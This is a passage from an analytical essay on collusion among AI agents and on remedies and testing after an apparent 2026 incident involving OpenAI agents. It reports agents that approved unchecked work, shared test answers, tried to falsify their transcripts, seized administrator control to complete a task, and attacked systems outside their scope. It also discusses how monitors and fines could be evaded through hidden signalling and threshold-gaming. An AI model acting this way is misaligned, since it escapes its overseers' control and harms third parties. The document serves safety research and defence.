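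Cooperative training might also make reviewers protect their teammates. A reviewer that defers to other agents could pass the specific fault another agent asks it to ignore, whereas a blind spot hides whichever faults a model happens to miss. There is little evidence that this happens, though. The saboteurs in the code-review study had an incentive to cheat, the reviewers studied by Shen and colleagues mostly failed to look, and colluding pairs in the review game still rejected nearly all the faulty work they could inspect.

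Cooperative training could improve oversight in some cases. The two advertising agents would both expect to do better if they agreed to ask the manager, and agents with practice in making and keeping agreements might be able to do so. But they could use the same skill to agree on a plan that leaves the manager out.

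## What reduces collusion without losing useful cooperation?

Developers could prevent most collusion by keeping agents completely apart, but they would lose the work agents do well together. A better remedy would stop agents from approving unchecked work or sharing test answers, while still letting them accept sound work and pass on what a teammate needs.

### Rewarding the evidence behind a verdict

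Haochen Luo and colleagues designed *PROVE* to stop agents in the review game from accepting work without its complete log, which is too long to send. The researchers left the game and its feedback unchanged, so breaking the rule still usually scored better there. They changed only the reward that adjusts the model's parameters:

| What the reviewer received | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Full log, work correct | +1 | −1 |
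| Full log, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| No full log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting earns 0 and accepting earns −1, whether or not the work is correct. Rejecting is therefore better however reliable the partner is, so the developer doesn't have to raise the penalty as agents improve. When the log arrives, a correct verdict earns 1, so an agent that rejected everything unread would miss that reward when the work is correct.

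A ten-episode game involves hundreds of calls to the model but only 20 verdicts. If every step in a game received the same credit, training would reinforce an improper acceptance whenever the rest of that game went better than average. *PROVE* instead rewards each step according to the result it controls. A verdict gets its own reward from the table. A message gets the average of the two agents' verdict rewards, because it affects what both can check. A private note gets the reward for the agent's next verdict, because the agent reads the note before giving that verdict. Each step in solving the agent's own task gets +1 if the final answer is correct and −1 if not.

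The algorithm then compares each step with the same step in other games played on the same tasks:

$$A = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}.$$

Here $r$ is the step's reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of that reward across the games, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose an agent without the log rejects in three games and accepts in a fourth. The average reward is −0.25, so each rejection gets a value of about +0.6 and the acceptance about −1.7. Training makes the rejections more likely even if the agents colluded elsewhere in those games.

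The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on 192 games of six episodes and tested it on ten new sequences of ten episodes. Both agents accepted without the log in 65.0% of episodes before training and 1.0% (one episode) afterwards. The agents solved 86.5% of their own tasks after training, compared with 87.0% before, though the test was too small to rule out a drop of about five points.

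Rewarding agents for their own work helped them solve more tasks and collude less. A third of the way through training, agents trained with the full method solved 86.7% of their tasks and colluded in 8.3% of episodes, while those trained without that reward solved 80.8% and colluded in 25.0%. Training only an agent's reviewing can make it worse at everything else, because it uses the same parameters for both.

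The trained behavior also held when the game changed. When the researchers reworded the rule, untrained agents colluded in 51.7% of episodes and trained agents in none. When they doubled the message limit, the rates were 51.7% and 1.7%. A trained agent paired with an untrained one accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position. A developer could therefore train a reviewer without training every agent it is paired with.

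The trained agents still cooperated. When messages were long enough to carry the logs, agents that received a complete log accepted the work 92.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as before. Properly supported approvals of correct work rose from 40.5% to 50.5% of verdicts. Agents still approved a good deal of work without a log that passed the strict check, but in most of those cases they had received a log that was nearly complete or in a slightly different format.

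These results all come from one two-player game with one rule, which a program can check by comparing text. The method does not cover the many reviews that depend on judgement, such as whether a design is safe. The researchers did not test whether the training makes agents less likely to fix prices or to look for other agents when they should be working alone. The method also needs an evidence record that agents cannot alter, but the agents in the Hugging Face incident had been testing ways to falsify their transcripts.

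*PROVE* also teaches agents to obey a rule but doesn't ensure that the rule is sensible. When no logs can be delivered, an agent that follows the rule rejects all its partner's work, good or bad. A developer who wants useful reviews still has to provide a way to send the evidence.

### What agents can reach and remember

Other measures change the agents' surroundings, not the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends giving every running agent its own identity, linked to a person responsible for it. Separate identities make it easier to trace each agent's actions and to cut off one agent without stopping the rest.

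Removing a shared login does not stop agents from communicating if they can all still write to the same place. OpenAI removed the shared login from new tasks on 5 and 6 July, and agents started a new message board on 8 July. A read-only store would still have let agents install software, while barely disrupting legitimate work. Programming teams need to edit shared files, but a developer can give each team its own folder instead of one that thousands of unrelated agents can reach.

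Official channels with complete logs let agents cooperate where people can see it. Reid and colleagues suggest replacing free text with forms where possible. In their example, a chatbot asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney without mentioning the departure airport. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. A form with an empty airport field would have prompted it to ask. The form would improve cooperation in this case, but forms also make it harder to report problems that their designers did not foresee.

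Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) point out in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* that agents can get around such limits by signalling through the timing or order of their actions. A separate model could also reword every message, which Reid and colleagues say removes many hidden signals but not all. Rewording would ruin any message that has to arrive exactly as written, including the logs in the review game.

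Using a monitor from another developer reduces the risk of shared blind spots, but different models can still mislead one another. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in which OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When Claude Sonnet was asked to look it up, it created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them there wasn't one. A monitor from another developer may also be weaker than the agents it watches, and using one can mean sending confidential work to a second company.

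Shi and colleagues found that agents in the review game colluded less when they could see less history. This is a serious drawback on long projects, where an agent that forgets may repeat mistakes or lose track of what its teammates have done. A developer could delete only the feedback on past reviews and keep the project notes, but this might not be enough, since deleting the past chat had no effect on one of the models in *Sticky Collusion*. Agents trained with *PROVE* kept their full memory, which avoided the problem of forgetting.

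Fixing tasks that cannot be done honestly interferes least with teamwork, because it removes a reason to collude without restricting communication. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but the interface had no setting for it. The agent took administrator control of the computer, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI tries to fix such tasks, but the scale of its training makes it hard to find them all. It could also include tasks it knows are impossible and reward agents for reporting this, while giving no credit for the same report on a solvable task. Otherwise, agents might learn to give up whenever a task is hard.

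### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's remedies are tighter security, more monitoring, changes to training and clearer rules for responding to incidents. Risky code must now run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can reach, and developing tools that use its own models to search for weaknesses.

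OpenAI has extended chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and testing of its leading models. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. It estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made it after studying their transcripts. A monitor may do worse on behaviour that nobody has seen before. Frequent false alarms would also interrupt legitimate work.

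OpenAI plans to teach safety reasoning earlier in training and to use models that penalise misbehaviour in more of its reinforcement learning. It also plans to train agents more on interactions with each other, to make them robust against messages from unverified channels. This extra training comes closest to addressing the message boards, but the plan does not specify whether an agent should ignore such a message, report it or check who sent it. The plan also does not include changes to how OpenAI rewards delegation, although the company believes that training with the collaboration tool started the habit.

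By September, OpenAI had tests related to the incident for a new model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a honeypot test, which gives a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. Six days after publication, OpenAI updated the card to caution that seeing no failures in tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. This is especially relevant to message boards, which may appear only when thousands of agents run at once.

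After the incident, OpenAI measured how often agents tried to compromise infrastructure during the ExploitGym hacking test. It found that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when a model runs with the setup used in OpenAI's products, which includes instructions to stay within bounds, rather than the lighter instructions used for research models. The reduction came from changing the model's instructions and surrounding software, not its training.

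This result is encouraging because the setup already exists, but it is preliminary, and OpenAI's report attributes it to the ChatGPT setup in one place and to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, in another. The test also measures attacks on infrastructure, not communication, so an agent that shared answers through an ordinary folder might pass. If a 100-fold reduction cut the share of agents attacking infrastructure from 5% to 0.05%, a run of 30,000 agents would still include about 15 attackers.

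OpenAI's products can also have a second model review any action that needs extra permissions. In early tests on transcripts from the incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Nobody outside the company has evaluated the plan as a whole. METR (2026), which published the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, states that OpenAI's planned remedies were outside its scope.

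### Lessons from human cartels

Idowu and colleagues sort long-standing methods for breaking up cartels into sanctions, leniency for informers, monitoring and audits, market design, and governance, and adapt each to AI agents. Most of these adaptations are still proposals.

Leniency works by making each cartel member afraid that another will confess first. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it revealed the cartel. For pricing agents, Idowu and colleagues describe a scheme that guarantees the income of the first seller to cut its price, even if its rivals retaliate.

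The earlier example of two sellers shows why this could work. Each earned 10 per round by colluding, 15 by undercutting once, and 5 per round in the price war that followed. If the guarantee kept the undercutting seller's later profits at 10 per round, that seller would earn 15 once and 10 per round afterwards, which is more than it would earn by colluding, however patient it is. The threat of a price war would then no longer deter undercutting. But agents might take turns colluding and confessing to collect the guarantee, or file false reports against competitors. An agent that learned to charge high prices by trial and error may also not recognise that it has anything to confess.

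Audits are difficult for a different reason, because copies of a model often act alike without colluding. Idowu and colleagues suggest replaying an episode with the agents' messages removed to see whether the coordination continues. If it stops, the messages probably mattered. Auditing some episodes at random would make it harder for agents to behave well only when they expect a check.

Market design tries to make collusion unstable. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can secretly underbid the rest and win before they can react. A market could similarly show selling agents their rivals' prices only after a delay or as averages. Limiting this information does little harm between competitors, who are not supposed to coordinate anyway, but a similar limit would severely hinder a programming team, whose members need to see each other's latest changes.

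The best test of sanctions on language-model agents is in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). The researchers simulated a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms each made two products, and they could collude by dividing the market so that each dominated one product. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions: no rules, a written ban on collusion in the prompt, and rules that a program enforced.

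The program checked the firms' public output figures for signs of market division. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could finally suspend a firm. Firms that resumed competing could earn credits that reduced their fines.

Severe collusion occurred in 50.0% of runs without rules, 44.4% with the written ban and 5.6% with enforcement. GPT-5 Mini colluded more under the written ban than with no rules. Pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as identical pairs, so mixing models does not reliably break up a cartel when both firms profit from it.

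The fines may not have caused all of the improvement. Under the enforced rules, firms also received a notice every round about what the program was watching, their current status and how to recover, whereas the written ban never changed. In *Sticky Collusion*, one model responded much more to a penalty that came with an explanation than to the same penalty without one. The threat of sanctions alone also didn't keep most firms compliant. The program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 427 fines and 303 warnings.

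The same detector would not work in a team that is meant to cooperate, because it treats specialisation as a sign of collusion, and subagents under an orchestrator are supposed to specialise. A developer would instead have to look for cooperation that breaks a particular rule, such as an exchange between agents told to work alone.

Sanctions also need someone with the power to impose them. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems where one organisation controls every agent, systems where several organisations share rules, and the open internet, where nobody is in charge. A company can restrict its own agents. But in a shared marketplace, the company behind a colluding agent usually profits at customers' expense, so it has little reason to restrain the agent voluntarily. They therefore recommend that marketplaces make monitoring compulsory and watch for matching price rises across all sellers.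 On the open internet, an agent can return under a new identity, and a developer can replace a banned agent with a slightly altered copy.

### Does punishment teach agents to hide collusion?

The obvious objection to sanctions is that agents may respond by colluding more discreetly. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for when a sanction should deter a profit-seeking agent:

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi,$$

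where $p$ is the chance of detection, $S$ is the cost of the sanction and $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from colluding. But an agent that can hide its collusion faces a smaller $p$.

Suppose collusion brings an extra profit of 100 and a monitor catches open collusion half the time. Hiding the collusion takes effort worth 20 and lowers the chance of detection to 10%. Without a fine, agents collude openly, because that brings 100 rather than 80. With a fine of 400, open collusion loses 100 on average but hidden collusion still gains 40, so the agents hide their collusion instead of stopping.

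A fine of 1,000 would deter hidden collusion too, because agents would now lose 20 on average by attempting it. But if the monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest cooperation, the larger fine also costs honest agents an average of 50 each time they cooperate, so they would stop cooperating whenever they gained less than that. It is therefore better to improve detection than to keep raising fines.

The July incident partly supports the objection, since the agents tried to deceive the scorer they expected. But OpenAI found that none of the agents' observed attempts to falsify their actions changed the logs its graders and monitors read, and that the agents wrote very openly about these attempts in their chains of thought.

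That openness could disappear if developers trained agents to satisfy the monitors. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the agents' messages and the monitors' scores out of any training reward. They cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who warn that pressure on a model's chain of thought can teach it to obscure its reasoning. They also cite an experiment in which GPT-4o agents playing repeated games developed simple number signals that could support hidden collusion. The experiment is evidence that models can signal this way, but not that punishment leads them to do so.

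*PROVE* is evidence that training against collusion does not always teach agents to hide it. The trained agents mostly stopped accepting work without the log, which they would have kept doing if they had learned only to sound compliant. Even when a trained agent wrote a note relaxing the rule after its rejection was scored as wrong, it accepted work without the log in the next episode only 9% of the time, compared with 72% before training. Agents had nothing to gain from disguising their reasoning, because a program checked whether the log had arrived. However, the game offered no hidden way to collude, so it could not show whether agents would have used one.

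The Cournot firms had more room to adapt. Under the enforced rules, a firm could qualify for relief from fines only if the sum of the squared market shares, a standard measure of concentration, was at most 0.65. With two firms, one could hold about 77% of a product's sales and still meet that limit. Other signals could still flag such a firm, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to stay just within fixed limits. They publish the rules so that anyone can check how the program enforces them. For automatic limits on shared resources, Reid and colleagues instead advise keeping the triggers secret so that agents cannot game them. A marketplace could publish what it forbids while keeping some detection methods private.

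Developers can also choose measures that leave agents with less to gain from hiding. Repairing an impossible task removes a reason to cheat, and making a store read-only removes a channel even if nobody monitors it. When developers penalise collusion in training, they can base the penalty on facts that a program can verify, as *PROVE* does, and use chain-of-thought monitors only to raise alarms. OpenAI plans to rely on such monitors while training against misbehaviour with models that score it. Its plan does not specify whether those models will read the agents' reasoning. If they do, the training could make the monitors less reliable.

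## Does collusion learned from cooperative training get too little attention?

People who call this problem neglected could mean that researchers study it too little, that developers test for it too little before releasing a model, or that it carries too little weight in written arguments for a model's safety. These claims need separate answers, and some of those answers changed between July and November 2026.

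### Research

The Cooperative AI Foundation called the risks from groups of agents "under-appreciated" in *New Report*, its February 2025 announcement of the survey by Hammond and colleagues. It said that most research and policy discussion concerned single agents or less advanced AI, but gave no count of papers or funding to support this. The foundation exists to promote research on cooperation in AI, so it knows the field well but also has an interest in its growth.

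Many researchers study collusion in general, but far fewer study whether training agents in teams causes it. Economists were simulating price-fixing algorithms by 2020, and in 2026 several research groups tested whether language models approve unchecked work, copy cheating or accept secret communication channels.

The way surveys classify collusion may be part of the reason. *A Survey of Collusion Risk in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describes three strategies: coordinating tacitly by learning from one another's behaviour, forming cartels in ordinary language, and hiding messages in innocent-looking text. The survey has no category for cooperation that agents learned in team training and carried over to other tasks.

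That gap is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because the survey covers agents that compete in markets, which excludes agents with a shared reward. It also sorts collusion by how agents coordinate, not by why they do it, and agents that had learned to help any teammate could use all three strategies. For example, the OpenAI agents on the message board wrote to one another in plain English, as a cartel might.

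Still, a classification influences what people work on. The survey's priorities are better ways to tell collusion from legitimate cooperation, agents that verifiably compete, and laws that make someone accountable. Better detection would help whatever the cause of the collusion. But building agents to compete wouldn't prevent collusion among agents that are supposed to work alone, and none of the three priorities would lead a developer to examine the team reward used in training.

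Hammond and colleagues come closer to addressing this question. One of their seven risk factors is selection pressure, meaning that competition, repeated deployment and continual learning can favour undesirable behaviour. Anderson addresses the question directly by comparing kinds of group training, but the comparison appears in a blog post written after the Hugging Face incident and includes no new experiments.

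Researchers have paid too little attention to the cause of collusion, but not to collusion as a whole. The main evidence on the cause is still OpenAI's search of its own training records. Lack of access explains part of this gap, since only developers can retrain the leading models. But academic researchers who trained small models in teams could easily have added tests where people want agents to work alone.

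### Testing before release

Anderson complained on 26 August 2026 that system cards contain hardly any tests of groups of agents. Eight days later, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which has a section on unintended communication between agents.

OpenAI first looked at how models reason during the hardest ExploitGym hacking tasks, the kind that preceded the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about other agents and possibly contacting them in 43% of sampled attempts. Astra considered this in under 4% of attempts and arguably tried to make contact in 0.2%.

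OpenAI also built a test around a fake message board. The agent has a browsing task but no internet connection, and the board is stored in its browser. Messages on the board urge it to reveal private information, promise favours or approve illicit access. OpenAI revised the test repeatedly to make bad behaviour more likely.

| Result in the message-board test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
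| Found the board | At least 97.5% | At least 97.5% |
| Engaged with it | 84% | 27% |
| Followed its improper instructions | 52% | 0% |

Anderson's description of system cards was therefore out of date almost immediately, at least for OpenAI. The results are also encouraging, though the fall from 43% to under 4% is hard to interpret because OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its chain of thought. Astra may sometimes think about other agents without writing it down. The message-board results are more convincing because they measure what the agents did.

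Even at Astra's rate of 0.2%, about 60 agents in a run of 30,000 on tasks this hard would try to make contact, and one can be enough to start a message board.

The message-board test also leaves out much of what happened that summer. Its messages are prewritten, so no group can form and develop its own rules. It measures whether agents obey harmful instructions, but the first OpenAI agents to use the software store asked for a file and swapped useful information. An agent could ignore every planted instruction and still trade test answers with a stranger.

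OpenAI also acknowledges that none of its measurements cover communication between agents working for the same user in the same copy of Codex, its programming tool, although the company noticed such communication in internal testing. This is probably the most common situation in which customers' agents could meet. It is also hard to judge, because the user might welcome the help.

Anthropic has also widened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Impossible tasks are relevant to collusion even when only one agent is tested, because they gave OpenAI's agents a reason to look for help. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the November system card for Claude's next release, titles one section of the alignment assessment "The Anti-Swarm", which suggests that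 the assessment now covers groups of agents.

Outside evaluators have not made up for the lack of attention to collusion. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 before release and used five tasks to test whether it could greatly speed up AI research, but did not try to assess its alignment. For the Astra card, the UK's AI Security Institute simulated hard hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute based this test on real incidents, but the victims were simulated software projects, and the test did not measure cooperation between agents.

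Models also increasingly notice that they are in a test. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity indicated that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A message board full of prewritten posts may be especially easy to recognise as fake.

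In August, critics could fairly say that developers hardly tested for this kind of collusion. By November, OpenAI had introduced new tests, and a better criticism was that they measure how one agent reacts to a staged encounter, whereas the incident arose from hundreds of agents reacting to each other.

### Weight in safety arguments

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It distinguishes pervasive misalignment, where a model has harmful aims across many situations, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some. Anderson classes the OpenAI incident as context-dependent because the agents were trying to score well on a particular test, not pursuing a hidden goal everywhere.

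Anthropic spends about twelve pages arguing that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It spends about two arguing that undetected context-dependent misalignment has low expected harm, then ten on whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. None of the headings for the report's eight main claims on misalignment mentions groups of agents. Anthropic does list as a limitation that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

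Anderson calls the report generally thoughtful and its assessment of present risk broadly reasonable, but thinks Anthropic underestimates the chance that many agents will fail together. This could happen because they all read the same harmful text or because a bad idea spreads from agent to agent. Showing that a model has no lasting secret goal would not rule out either kind of failure.

An average failure rate can't rule them out either. In the test described in the Astra card, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra produce a new last turn for each conversation, leaving the earlier turns unchanged. A monitor flagged 34 of the results (0.063%) as serious, meaning a reasonable user would probably not expect the action and would strongly object to it.

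Suppose 10,000 agents work at the same time and fail at this rate, so that on average about six do something serious. If their failures are unrelated, the number will be fairly close to six every time. If the failures all share one cause, the average is the same, but usually none of the agents fail, and about once in 1,600 times all 10,000 fail together. Security staff can deal with six misbehaving agents but probably not 10,000. OpenAI's simulation could not distinguish the two cases because it ran each task separately.

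Real failures would fall somewhere between these extremes, and the evidence about where is mixed. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, who examined how misaligned ideas spread between agents and found the risk easy to reduce at present. Anderson suspects this finding may be partly because the ideas that would really spread in a large group are hard to simulate.

The summer's incidents led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It made the change in its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, explaining that recent disclosures about how models behaved in hacking tests had made it less certain. Three weeks later, it kept the rating at low for Opus 5.5.

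So at least one developer already counts incidents of this kind in its safety argument, though as a general reason for doubt. Anderson's criticism is mostly about later models, which will be more capable and will probably have trained more in groups. Anderson and Anthropic disagree only slightly about current models.

### Why developers might overlook it

Cooperation between agents is a selling point. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists "multi-agent orchestration" among the capabilities it tested, alongside coding and mathematics, so a model that works better with other agents counts as a better model. Developers also compete on how quickly their models can finish large jobs. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) advertises that the models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Anthropic does not attribute this to a team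 of agents, but dividing the work is an obvious way to finish such a job sooner. A developer would be reluctant to find fault with the training that teaches agents to work together. But customers don't want agents that break into other companies, so developers also have a commercial reason to pay attention to collusion.

Single agents are also much easier to test. For its coding simulation, OpenAI needed a language model to imitate the tools that Astra called. When another model had to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. To test a group, a developer would have to run or imitate every other agent as well as the tools. One early message could also change how the whole group behaves, so the developer would have to repeat the test many times.

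Secrecy about training makes it hard for outsiders to help. A LessWrong post about Anthropic's experiments on groups of agents notes that Mythos 5 coordinates far better than earlier models, but could not establish whether Anthropic had trained for this or it had emerged by itself. Outsiders can measure how such a model behaves but can only guess why, which fits the imbalance in the research.

Finally, a habit that usually helps is hard to recognise as a fault. Suppose agents contact each other in 1,000 tasks, and the contact is unwanted in 10 of them. A reviewer who checks 50 tasks at random has about a 60% chance of seeing no unwanted contact. A reviewer who does see a bad case may not recognise it, because a message that shares a test answer can look just like one that shares a bug fix. OpenAI staff who saw agents using the message board before July did not treat the communication itself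 as a reason to stop.

These reasons make neglect plausible, but they don't prove that it happened. They also seem to matter much less after a serious incident. OpenAI's new tests appeared about six weeks after it announced its agents' role in the break-in, even though cooperation was still as valuable and groups were still as hard to test.

### The case that it gets enough attention

Attention grew quickly once the incidents became public. Anthropic published its experiments on groups of agents in August. In September, the news site Semafor reported on eight simulations by the company Emergence AI of how leading models handle cybersecurity threats (Angelo, 2026, *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*). By November, researchers had trained a model to stop approving unchecked work. Researchers are therefore working on collusion, but most of this work measures or reduces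 the behaviour and does not trace it to its source.

Sceptics can also argue that the problem is ordinary reward hacking, which developers already work on. OpenAI's results with Astra are good evidence for this. After the incident, the company planted a shortcut in the systems surrounding some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never attacked it. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in Astra's other training tasks, but had not built any to target this test. Astra also responded far less to the planted message board. If general training against cheating produced both improvements, developers may not need a separate programme for collusion.

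The comparison does not establish that, because Astra differs from Sol in many ways and OpenAI has not reported which differences reduced Astra's interest in other agents. *PROVE* offers clearer evidence that modest training can reduce collusion. Its retrained model colluded less in the review game than any model in the original study, including the leading commercial ones, though the result covers only one rule in one game.

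Another reason to worry less is that agents are often bad at working together. Anthropic observes that they do well when they can treat another agent as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. They struggle when the other agents are more like colleagues, with their own goals and nobody in charge. Secret collusion would usually require this harder kind of cooperation.

Agents may also stop one another from cheating. Clark describes a Google DeepMind study in which agents worked on mathematical problems ranging from simple exercises to open conjectures. They had a public bulletin board, private messages and a shared library of every successful solution. One agent found a way to exploit the evaluation system, and cheating emerged in the group, but other agents later challenged it without human prompting.

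DeepMind's agents had a tool for reporting bugs and grievances, although nobody was actively monitoring it. Some of OpenAI's agents in July thought they had no way to report anything. That difference may have mattered, but the task may have mattered too, since an agent trying to prove a theorem has less reason to defend a cheat than one that believes its task is impossible.

The argument that poor coordination makes collusion less dangerous will probably get weaker, because developers are working to make agents coordinate better. Mythos 5 already settles disputes with other agents far more often than earlier Claude models, and Anthropic considers it crucial that agents learn to coordinate effectively.

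### How much attention would be proportionate?

If collusion between agents is just reward hacking with more participants, developers need to do only a little more than they do now. They could add other agents to the tests they already use for cheating, and keep fixing impossible tasks. A separate research field would mostly duplicate existing work.

If the main protection is that agents coordinate badly, developers should check regularly that this is still true. They could run the same group test on every major new model and put more resources into the problem only when the results change. The test would need live agents, because a message board filled with prewritten posts cannot show how well a group works together.

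Much more attention would be justified if cooperative training is a substantial cause of collusion, because developers use this training to improve their main products and are likely to use it more each year. In that case, every developer that trains agents in teams should measure how the training affects agents that are supposed to work alone, and publish the results as routinely as its teamwork scores.

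If Anderson is right, a developer's safety argument would have to include evidence about how failures cluster as well as how often they occur. The developer would also have to use monitors that are unlikely to fail for the same reason as the agents they watch.

Someone who doubts that cooperative training causes collusion should still want to find out. Suppose that changing the training would sacrifice performance worth 100 to a developer, and would prevent harm worth 400 if the training is a substantial cause and nothing if it isn't. A sceptic who puts the chance that it is at 20% expects a benefit of 80, which is too little to justify the change without more evidence. But an experiment that reliably settled the question first would be worth up to 60, because there is a 20% chance that it would lead the developer to make a change with a net benefit of 300.
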